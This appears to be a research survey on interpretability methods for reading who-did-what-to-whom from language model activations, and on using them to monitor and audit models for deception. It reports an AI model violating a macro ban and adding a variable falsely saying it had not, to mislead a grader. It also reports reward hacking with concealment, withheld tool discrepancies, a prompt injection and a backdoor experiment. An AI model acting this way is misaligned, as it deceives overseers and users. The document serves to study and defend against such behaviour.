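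The top words are not necessarily ones the model is about to write. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in several middle layers.

The *J-space* is the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 directions. Different activations use different directions, so the J-space is not a fixed subspace like those in the earlier experiments. The J-space part of an activation is the J-space vector closest to it, and these parts never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations.

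This small part strongly affects what the model reports. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split each item's vector into its J-space part and the rest, then replaced one of these with the same part of another item's vector. The new item was among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials when they replaced the J-space part and in 5 per cent when they replaced the rest, although the rest contains about 93 per cent of the variation.

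However, the lens outputs a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues note that if the words are "spider", "legs" and "eight", the list does not show how these concepts are bound together. They leave open whether the J-space has structure that binds them.

Dawlah and colleagues also used a variant, the R-lens, which they describe as indexing its directions by relation instead of by word. But its developers, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), present it in *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers* as a drop-in replacement for the J-lens that still produces a ranked list of words. They change only how the Jacobian is computed, for instance by treating the rescaling step in each layer as a constant, which reduces the errors that build up over many layers. This made the readouts from early layers clearer in all but the smallest models they tested. Results with the R-lens therefore show whether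 a finding depends on how the directions were estimated, but the R-lens is no better suited to reading relations than the J-lens.

### Roles inside and outside J-space

Dawlah and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the only one of the three trained to follow instructions. Their main sentences paired doctor with nurse, teacher with student, and driver with passenger. They arranged the sentences in groups of four, one for each combination of a noun's role (agent or patient) and its position (first or second). They illustrate how they scored answers to "Who treated someone?" with an example about a doctor and a lawyer.

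| Sentence | Doctor's role | $\log \dfrac{P(\text{doctor})}{P(\text{lawyer})}$ |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The sign depends on the role rather than the position. There were 600 such groups, or 2,400 sentences, split equally among four types: simple actives and passives, clefts ("It was the doctor who ..."), relative clauses, and *datives*, which describe giving.

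For each sentence, they took the residual stream about three quarters of the way through the model and divided it into a J-space part, built from 16 lens directions, and the remainder. They then trained linear probes on the whole vector, on each part, and on 16 random directions. At the last token, the probes identified the role with these accuracies:

| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
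|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Everything except the J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| 16 random directions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Removing the J-space part has little effect, and the J-space part alone does slightly worse than random directions. This is good evidence that the readable role information in these models is not mainly in the J-space.

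The high scores in the first row are less informative about roles because the probe was trained and tested on the same two nouns and the same few constructions. The probe can't identify the agent from word order or voice alone, since the doctor is the agent when first in an active sentence and when second in a passive one. But if the vector separates "doctor first, passive" from the other combinations, the probe can learn which role goes with each. This may explain much of the gap between these scores and Denning and colleagues' scores below 0.60 on unfamiliar constructions, though the models and tasks also differ.

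### Probes that multiply

The linear probe might have missed role information in the J-space because that information takes another form. Suppose one number in an activation is +1 for "doctor" and −1 for "nurse". A second number is the product of the first and the role, with +1 for agent and −1 for patient:

| Noun | Role | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | agent | +1 | +1 |
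| Doctor | patient | +1 | −1 |
| Nurse | agent | −1 | −1 |
| Nurse | patient | −1 | +1 |

Multiplying the two numbers always recovers the role, but no weighted sum of them can recover it. A *quadratic probe* can, because its inputs include products of pairs of entries. Dawlah and colleagues tried one in case the model binds roles by a tensor product.

At the noun's own token, the quadratic probe's accuracy on the J-space part was close to chance, at 0.522 in Qwen and 0.449 in Gemma-3-12B. Another non-linear probe did about as well, and both probes did better on random directions. Varying the linear probe's penalty on large weights raised its accuracy on the J-space part to at most 0.645, compared with 0.678 to 0.724 on random directions.

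These checks make a hidden non-linear code less likely but do not rule it out. The quadratic probe used about 2,000 randomly chosen products of two entries, while a vector with 5,120 entries, as in Qwen, has about 13 million such products. The probe would probably miss a role that depended on a few specific products, though a random sample could be enough to detect one spread over many.

### Transfer to new nouns

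When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two noun pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the last token fell far below chance. It was 0.283 for the whole residual stream, 0.281 for the remainder and 0.320 for the J-space part. A probe trained to identify the agent among doctors, nurses, teachers and students was thus usually wrong about drivers and passengers. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing set-up, because it happened with every source.

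The tensor product formula suggests why such a probe may fail. The last token's vector covers the whole sentence, which always has both an agent and a patient. Reversing the roles of the doctor and the nurse changes the vector by

$$W\big((f_{\text{doctor}} - f_{\text{nurse}}) \otimes (r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}})\big)$$

up to its sign. This direction depends on the difference between a doctor and a nurse. For the other pair, it depends on the difference between a driver and a passenger, which could be unrelated or even point the opposite way. A probe could then fail on new pairs although the model represents the roles perfectly well. To avoid this, the probe would have to take the noun in question as an input, as unbinding does when it compares the result with every possible filler.

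The noun's own token is a better place to test transfer, because the question there is only whether that noun is the agent. Accuracy on new pairs was 0.594 to 0.644 for the whole residual stream and 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space part. So some role information transfers, but much less than the scores of 0.975 to 0.989 might suggest. In Qwen, 16 random directions did better (0.713) than the whole stream (0.594), although they contain less information. A probe with 5,120 weights trained on only two noun pairs probably picks up many details of those nouns. More noun pairs would give a better estimate.

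### Steering and removal

To test whether the model uses these roles, Dawlah and colleagues computed a direction that makes the model more likely to name a given noun as the agent, and pushed activations along or against it. In Gemma-3-12B, the log ratio in the doctor example would typically rise by 0.94 or fall by 0.99, while a random direction changed it by 0.01. In Qwen, the direction did not steer the answers this way.

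But a push can favour the answer "doctor" without changing who treated whom. To separate the two, Dawlah and colleagues looked at the gap $G$ between the log ratio when the noun is the agent and when it is the patient. If the push simply favours one answer, both ratios move equally and the gap stays the same. If it changes the noun's role, the gap should shrink. A push towards agent should mainly affect sentences where the noun is the patient, and a push towards patient should mainly affect the others. The binding score averages the shrinkage for the two pushes:

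$$\text{binding score} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta G_{\text{towards agent}} + \Delta G_{\text{towards patient}}\big)$$

The scores were slightly below zero. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, quadrupling the push changed the score from −0.013 to −0.181. The same increase along the direction for a noun that was not in the sentence changed it from −0.016 to −0.216, so the effect did not depend on the participants. In all three models, the role direction did no better than such controls.

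A check on a related editing method also failed. Dawlah and colleagues swapped the lens directions for two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should make the model more likely to answer with the other noun. They required a shift in probability of at least 0.05, but the largest was 0.0048. Gurnee and colleagues' successful swaps changed every token in the prompt, while these edits changed one token in one layer, so they may have been too weak. Dawlah and colleagues accept that this could also explain the steering result. They suggest next copying in the activation from the sentence with the opposite roles. If that does not reverse the answer, no direction applied at that token and layer can be expected to.

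They also removed the ten most active lens directions from the activation at a single token and compared the effect on questions about roles with the effect on questions about which participant matches a description of a profession. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the directions at the noun lowered accuracy on role questions from 99 to 74 per cent. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27.5 percentage points more on role questions than on the other questions. For random directions, the difference was 0.6 points. Two other lenses, including the R-lens, gave similar results, but removing the directions at the last token had no effect.

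In Qwen, removing the lens directions did no such damage, although it changed the activations about five times as much as removing random ones. Gemma-3-12B is harder to classify. Removing the lens directions at the noun lowered accuracy on roles from 88 to 74 per cent, and the extra loss was 27.3 points, almost the same as in the larger Gemma. But removing random directions also caused an extra loss of 10.1 points, and the two kinds of question already differed in difficulty before any removal. Dawlah and colleagues therefore count only Gemma-3-27B-IT as a positive result. That model is larger than the other Gemma and is the only one trained on instructions, so either difference could explain the result.

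The damage shows that the J-space matters for role questions in this model, but it doesn't show that the J-space stores the role. The J-space part at "doctor" might mainly record that this is a doctor, and the model might use this information at later tokens to connect the doctor with treating. The control questions about professions make this explanation less likely, but answering them may not require the same information at the same token.

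The dative sentences could have brought this study closer to a three-place relation. Dawlah and colleagues scored them by whether the noun was the giver or the recipient, and did not count them towards the requirement that a binding effect appear in at least two constructions. They say they report the datives separately, but the paper gives no separate figures for them. The thing given never changed roles in this study either.

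### Subspaces that create a pathway

A successful edit would not show that the model uses the role either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a subspace can change the answer by activating a part of the model that normally does nothing.

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first and third are +1 when Ana is the seller and −1 when Ben is, and the second is always 0. The model computes its answer as

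$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

and answers "Ana" if the output is positive. The first number is *disconnected*, because it varies with the seller but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third number does any work. Now patch from the text about Ben into the text about Ana, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally:

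| | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Text about Ana | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Text about Ben | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Ana's text, patched along (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The model now answers "Ben", as if the patch had changed the seller. But the third number, which the model normally uses, still represents Ana. The disconnected number differs between the texts, and the patch used that difference to switch on the dormant number.

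Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which someone gives something to one of two people, like the ones Munigety used. A trained direction inside a feed-forward layer seemed to carry the order of the two names, although earlier work had found that this layer hardly contributes to the task. They expect such directions to be common in feed-forward layers because these layers expand a vector and then compress it, so many directions in the expanded vector have no effect on the output. They think patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and found a direction there that further experiments confirmed.

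Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. In their view, such effects are facts about the geometry of a network, and methods should be able to discover them. They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in the feed-forward layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the original sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the patch shifts the model's preference between the two names.

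In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues also challenge the test for a misleading direction. Makelov and colleagues keep only the part of the direction that can affect the output and check whether the patch still works. Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied this test to the third number in an example like the one above and found that only 20 per cent of the effect remained, so the correct direction fails. By the same calculation, 40 per cent remains for the misleading direction. If the part that is kept is rescaled to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did in practice, the full effect remains for both. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions in this example.

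Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, both sides can agree that the patch left the third number unchanged, so it does not show how the model normally identifies the seller.

Removing the direction would not expose the problem in the example. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), which lowers the output from 1 to 0, just as removing the third number would. So the removal test Steele and colleagues used on their selectors cannot rule out a misleading subspace by itself, although the risk seems to be lower in the residual stream, where they worked.

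Patching a larger subspace works better. If we exchange both the first and the second number, the patched activation is (−1, 0, 1), and the model answers "Ana" again. If we exchange the third number and then the second as well, the answer stays "Ben". Researchers can also check whether patched activations contain values that never occur when the model reads ordinary text, such as the −1 in the second place.

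### A test for a bound triple

A test of whether a model binds three participants to one event should use texts in which pairs are not enough, like the two sets of sales. One such text uses "recommend":

- Ana recommended Cy to Eve.
- Ana recommended Di to Flo.
- Ben recommended Cy to Flo.
- Ben recommended Di to Eve.

Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that Ana recommended Gus to Eve, where Gus is someone mentioned elsewhere in the text. The model's answers to four questions would show what the edit changed:

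| Whom did ... | Before | Only this event | All Ana's recommendations | All recommendations to Eve | Every mention of Cy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana recommend to Eve? | Cy | Gus | Gus | Gus | Gus |
| Ana recommend to Flo? | Di | Di | Gus | Di | Di |
| Ben recommend to Flo? | Cy | Cy | Cy | Cy | Gus |
| Ben recommend to Eve? | Di | Di | Di | Gus | Di |

Only the third column shows what we would expect from editing one argument of a bound triple. The first question alone could not distinguish this outcome from the others. The same should hold when we edit only the recommender or only the recipient.

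The researcher should compute the edit from texts about other people and in other constructions, so that it cannot work by supplying a memorised answer. Edits of the same size along random directions, and along directions for people outside the event, would show how much any disturbance changes the answers. Copying the full activation from a text that actually says "Gus" would show whether an edit at that token and layer can work. If exchanging a small subspace works, exchanging a larger one should also work.

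The two studies meet some of these requirements:

| Requirement | Denning and colleagues | Dawlah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Three participants in each event | Yes | Only in the datives |
| Several events with shared participants | No | No |
| Each of the three arguments changed separately | No, giver and recipient trade places | No, two participants trade places |
| New words | No | Yes, with weak transfer at the noun |
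| New constructions | Yes | Not for the probes |
| Test of use | No | Yes, by steering and removal |
| Controls of equal strength | No edits to control | For steering, but not for removal in Qwen |

Much of the material for a better test already exists. Seven of Denning and colleagues' 12 constructions also work with "recommended", as in "It was Carla who Ben was recommended to by Ana". All three arguments in that sentence are people, so any of them can be swapped.

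## Checking what a model represents about agents

An auditor who reads a model's activations usually wants to know about agents. The auditor needs to know each agent's role to distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

Hiding has three arguments: the one who hides, the thing hidden and the one kept in the dark. Suppose a coding assistant works for a user, a developer is also present, and the activations contain the concepts *assistant*, *user*, *developer*, *hide* and *failed test*. One possibility is that the assistant hid the failed test from the user. But a test cannot hide anything, so the three agents can fill the other two roles in 3 × 2 = 6 ways:

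| Who hides the failed test? | From whom? | Reason for alarm about the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | Yes, the user may rely on broken code |
| Assistant | Developer | Yes, the developer cannot correct the fault |
| User | Assistant | No, the assistant is the one missing information |
| User | Developer | Only if the assistant helps |
| Developer | User | Only if the assistant helps |
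| Developer | Assistant | No, developers often keep tests from a model they are evaluating |

A monitor that detects only the concepts must raise an alarm in all six cases or in none. Identifying who hides the test is enough to pick out the first two cases, but determining whom to warn also requires the third argument.

As with the two sales, a list of roles is not enough once there is a second event. Suppose the assistant hides the failed test from the user, and the developer hides a price list from the assistant. The list then contains two hiders, two hidden things and two agents they were hidden from. Nobody hides things from themselves, so the assistant must have hidden something from the user. But it could have been the price list, which the assistant may have been told to keep confidential. We can rule out this innocent reading only if we also know which participants belong to the same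 event.

### Propositional probes

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) is an early attempt to turn activations into statements about who did what. Its texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The aim is to recover all six facts, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos), from the activations of Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

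The first step is to find the words, using a probe for each of the four domains (names, countries, occupations and foods) to classify the vector at every token in layer 20. Each probe has one direction per value, computed as the average activation for that value minus the average over all values. It outputs the value whose direction has the highest dot product with the vector, or nothing if every dot product is below a threshold. The result is an unordered list, such as Alice, Bob, Laos and Peru.

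The second step is to find the *binding subspace*, in which words that belong together have similar vectors. It builds on the tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found, which mark the first and second pair in a text:

1. Take a text such as "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru."
2. Move the two names' tags to the point halfway between them, and do the same for the two countries. The model can now only guess who lives where, so the correct answer has a probability of about 0.5.
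3. Add a small vector $x$ to Alice's activation and subtract it from Bob's. Add another vector $y$ to the activation for Laos and subtract it from the one for Peru.
4. Measure the probability of the correct answer, $F(x, y)$.

Separating only the names does not help, because the countries still have identical tags. Separating only the countries fails for the same reason. The answer improves only if $x$ and $y$ match, so the relevant quantity is the mixed second derivative, which measures their joint effect:

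$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

A standard decomposition of this matrix sorts its directions by strength. The 50 strongest, out of 5,120, were enough to swap which person is bound to which country. They also worked for a third person-country pair, although the texts used to find them had only two. A subspace trained directly on swaps between the first two pairs could not swap the second and third.

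If $U$ contains the 50 directions and $S$ their strengths, the similarity of two tokens with activations $z_s$ and $z_t$ is

$$d(s, t) = z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top z_t$$

The last step assembles the propositions. For each country, occupation or food in the list, the method picks the name with the highest similarity. For example, it picks Alice for Laos, and because Laos is a country, the proposition must be LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

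Feng and colleagues built the probes using simple templates, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. They measured overlap by dividing the number of propositions in both the probe's list and the correct list by the number in either. One wrong proposition out of six gives 5/7, or 0.71, and attaching all six attributes to the same person gives 3/9, or 0.33.

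| Text | Overlap, probes | Overlap, asking | All six correct, probes | All six correct, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% | 100% |
| Stories | 0.90 | 0.98 | 55% | 93% |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 26% | 40% |
| Stories, with prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.48 | 55% | 4% |
| Spanish, with backdoor | 0.68 | 0.00 | 9% | 0% |

The probes' overlap scores are within 10 per cent of those from asking the model, but the probes recover a whole story correctly only about half the time. They need the binding subspace. Replacing it with a random subspace of the same size reduced the overlap on templates to 0.33, the same score as attaching everything to one person.

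The last two rows show why reading activations is useful. The *prompt injection*, an instruction planted in the input, was "Always answer the opposite." It ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes. This isn't very surprising, since a model that deliberately gives wrong answers needs the right ones to avoid them. The *backdoor* is a harder test. Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly, which an English-speaking user might not notice. Questioning the model recovered none of the facts, while the probes still recovered most of them.

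In the gender bias test, the texts stated the genders and occupations of two people, and some of these pairings went against stereotype. Both methods did better when the text matched the stereotype, but the gap was smaller for the probes. Stereotypes thus seem to affect both how the model binds the facts and how it answers.

Word order also affected the probes. When a text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", the probes got both countries right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Requiring the probes to assign the countries to different people raised this to 76 per cent. With three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third. An audit would have to handle many more agents and less regular sentences.

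These results come from an older model in a world with four kinds of word. Feng and colleagues named role-filler binding as a next step. Since then, Dai and colleagues have found the grid that indexes relations as well as entities, and Dawlah and colleagues have looked for roles in J-space, mostly without success.

### What a three-place version would need

The propositions have two arguments, and the types of the words determine everything except which person goes with which attribute. For example, a country can only be where someone lives. Word types don't determine who is hiding something, because the assistant, the user and the developer are all agents and any of them could be doing it.

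The similarity score is symmetric, so it could show that the assistant and the user belong to the same event, but not who hid something from whom. The method also attaches each attribute to one name and has no way to represent an agent who takes part in several events.

One way to extend it would be to link each participant to a token $e$ that carries the event index, using a separate matrix for each role:

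$$\text{score}(a, t, u \mid e) = z_a^\top H_{\text{hider}}\, z_e + z_t^\top H_{\text{hidden}}\, z_e + z_u^\top H_{\text{kept from}}\, z_e$$

Here $a$ is the candidate for the hider, $t$ for the thing hidden and $u$ for the one it is hidden from. The method would choose the highest-scoring combination in which no agent fills two roles. Another probe would have to detect that the event is an act of hiding, since the participants' types no longer determine the relation.

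A researcher could find the matrices with the same procedure as before, by erasing the difference between two agents' roles and then looking for the changes that restore the model's answer to "Who hid the test?" Choosing $e$ is harder. At the word "hid", the model has not yet processed whom the assistant hid the test from, so $e$ would have to be a later token, such as the full stop. Another difficulty is that "the user" appears many times in a long transcript. A finding by Feng and colleagues may help here: "the former" and "the latter" share the tags of the people they refer to.

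### Explanations in sentences

A method that writes sentences could avoid the need for a separate probe for every word and role. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one that consists of two language models. The *verbaliser* receives a single activation $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a small error:

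$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbaliser}(h)) \rVert^2$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote while imagining what a model might be thinking at that point in the text. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The finished autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

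In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, so an explanation can describe something the model uses.

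Such a text could easily include the claim that the assistant is hiding a failed test from the user, but the claim may be false. The Alignment Forum post *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about an entity and 24 per cent of claims about a detail. Concealment is a theme, but who is hiding what from whom is closer to a detail. However, many of the false details are invented names and quotations, and choosing between two agents who are both in the text may be easier.

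There seems to be no published test of whether these explanations assign roles correctly. The closest is in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), which uses a released autoencoder for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Another model changed a single claim in an explanation, for example from trademark to copyright. The test was whether the reconstructor produced an activation closer to the real one from the original explanation than from the altered one. It did so 60.2 per cent of the time in 35 conversations, which is not clearly better than chance given the standard error of 6.7 points. By contrast, the original explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons.

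The test assumes that the original explanation is true. This is generous, since only 7.6 per cent of claims from the Alignment Forum post's own autoencoder for the same model were plausible at the end of training. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards chance.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2 per cent of them. The true share may be higher, because the method missed much of the information known to be in the activations. Many specific facts seem to be largely absent from the vector that this autoencoder's verbaliser reads, so training the verbaliser better might not help.

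Training may also do little to correct wrong roles. In Denning and colleagues' experiment, reversing who did what to whom changed a sentence's vector less than putting the sentence in the passive did. If the original and reversed sentences have nearly the same vector, a description with the wrong roles barely lowers the verbaliser's reconstruction score. More generally, a good reconstruction score does not guarantee true descriptions. An autoencoder in the Alignment Forum post started from deliberately false summaries and recovered 68 per cent of the variation, compared with 70 per cent for the normal one, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that false claims became more common in three open models as reconstruction improved.

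A researcher could easily test roles by writing texts for all six versions of the hidden test, in varied constructions, and collecting an explanation for each. A judge who sees only the explanation would then pick one of the six versions, so guessing would be right one time in six. The researcher could also swap "assistant" and "user" in an explanation, as with the rabbit and the mouse, and check whether the model's answer to "Who hid the test?" changes.

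*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test similar to the hidden-test example. A tool that Qwen needs is broken, and Qwen makes up a result without telling the user. A judge then looks in the explanations for phrases that suggest Qwen represents the result as made up, such as "mock license records". These phrases indicate that something is fake, but they don't necessarily show who is misleading whom. The results also varied so much between training runs that the paper does not use them to compare autoencoders.

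### Readouts in two laboratory audits

Anthropic used these autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe what the auditors asked.

In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. When the auditors looked into why, the explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and another method, which traces the influence of individual features, supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

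Identifying the roles would have helped here, because a reference to deception could fit either the testers, who were deceiving Opus with the rigged tool, or Opus, which was withholding the discrepancy from the user. The auditors used the timing of the reference to interpret it, but they did not test who the deceiver was.

The case from Mythos Preview is closer to the hidden test. The instructions forbade macros, which are shortcuts for generating code. The model used one anyway and added a variable falsely indicating that it had not. According to the explanations, the model was thinking about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it. This makes the model the deceiver and the grader its target. These roles are plausible and fit the code, but the published account reports no check with the roles reversed. The verbaliser is itself a language model and could have supplied the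 most likely story about a grader and a false label.

The auditors also asked whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was in a test. They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. This check is useful and needs to detect only the concept of an evaluation, as long as the model is the one being tested.

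That condition does not always hold. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The concept was present, but the model was presumably helping to write a test rather than taking one. We would expect such false alarms from a readout that does not distinguish roles.

These audits investigated why the model ignored a result, whether it was thinking about a grader and whether it suspected a test. None was designed to check roles, which the auditors could usually infer from the setting because it had one model, one user and at most one grader.

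### Leads, missed cases and false alarms

A readout can be useful even if it doesn't show who did what to whom. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that the model treated the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

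The same is true of a test in which an AI agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with access to explanations could identify the cause without seeing the training data. A mention of known biases in reward models was often enough to lead them toward it.

In the failed-test example, too, an auditor could use the words "hide" and "failed test" to find the right part of a log, and reading it may settle who hid what. How well this works depends on how many innocent cases contain the same words. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 transcripts, and the assistant is hiding something in 20 of them. An auditor who has time to read only 100, chosen at random, will find two of the 20 on average. Suppose the auditor also has a readout that classifies whether the assistant is the hider and is right 90 per cent of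 the time. Filtering with it would keep 18 of the 20 real cases and 98 of the 980 others, which leaves 116 transcripts to read. But this would discard two real cases, so it would be better to use the readout to decide which transcripts to read first.

The errors will probably also be systematic. A verbaliser trained on many stories about users who trick chatbots might write that the user is deceiving the assistant when the assistant is deceiving the user. An auditor who trusts that sentence would dismiss a real case, whereas a bare list of concepts would have left open who was deceiving whom.

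Each activation requires about 500 tokens of explanation, so auditors can read explanations for only a sample of a long transcript, which makes them more likely to miss cases. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model's suspicion that it was being tested showed up less often in the explanations than in its own words, apparently because few of the 50 sampled tokens were in the relevant passage. Roles may be even easier to miss, since McCoy and colleagues' edits suggest that a model spreads a word's role over the tokens that follow it.

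### Described agents and the model's own intentions

A correct readout of "the assistant is hiding the failed test from the user" could occur when the model is planning to hide the test, reading a story about another assistant that does so, or reading a message in which the user accuses it of doing so. The three arguments are the same in all of these cases, but only the first involves an intention of the model.

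Almost all the evidence on binding concerns agents described in a text. Feng and colleagues' probes recover where a character lives, and Prakash and colleagues' lookback mechanism retrieves what a character believes. A model needs such representations to understand a text about deception, whether or not it would deceive anyone. To distinguish the model's own intention from a representation of a described agent, a readout would have to show that the assistant in the relation is the model itself and that the event is something it is going to do.

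Denamganaï distinguishes facts determined by the text, facts determined by a single activation, and facts about the model's whole computation, such as what it plans. Claims about the model's plans are much harder to check than claims about the text, because researchers can compare claims about the text with the text itself but have no such record of the plans. Denamganaï's test covers only claims about the text.

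Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also could not observe whether a model believed it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect that belief. Making prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs of evaluation awareness in the explanations, and steering the model towards thinking it was in a test increased them. An auditor could similarly vary who has a reason to hide the failed test and check whether the roles in the readout change to match.

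The strongest evidence that a model represents an intention would be that altering the representation changes what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt in which a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward. Opus usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation read out from the model's activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, so the readout had captured something that influenced its choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

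The same approach could distinguish a plan to hide the failed test from a description of such a plan. Suppose the assistant has to write one report for the user and another for the developer, and without any edit it leaves the failed test out of the user's report. Before it writes either report, a researcher edits the activations so that they represent the test as hidden from the developer instead of the user. If the edit changes the model's plan, the test should now appear in the user's report and be missing from the developer's. If the activations only describe another assistant in a story, the edit should change the answer to "Who doesn't know about the test?" but not change either report.
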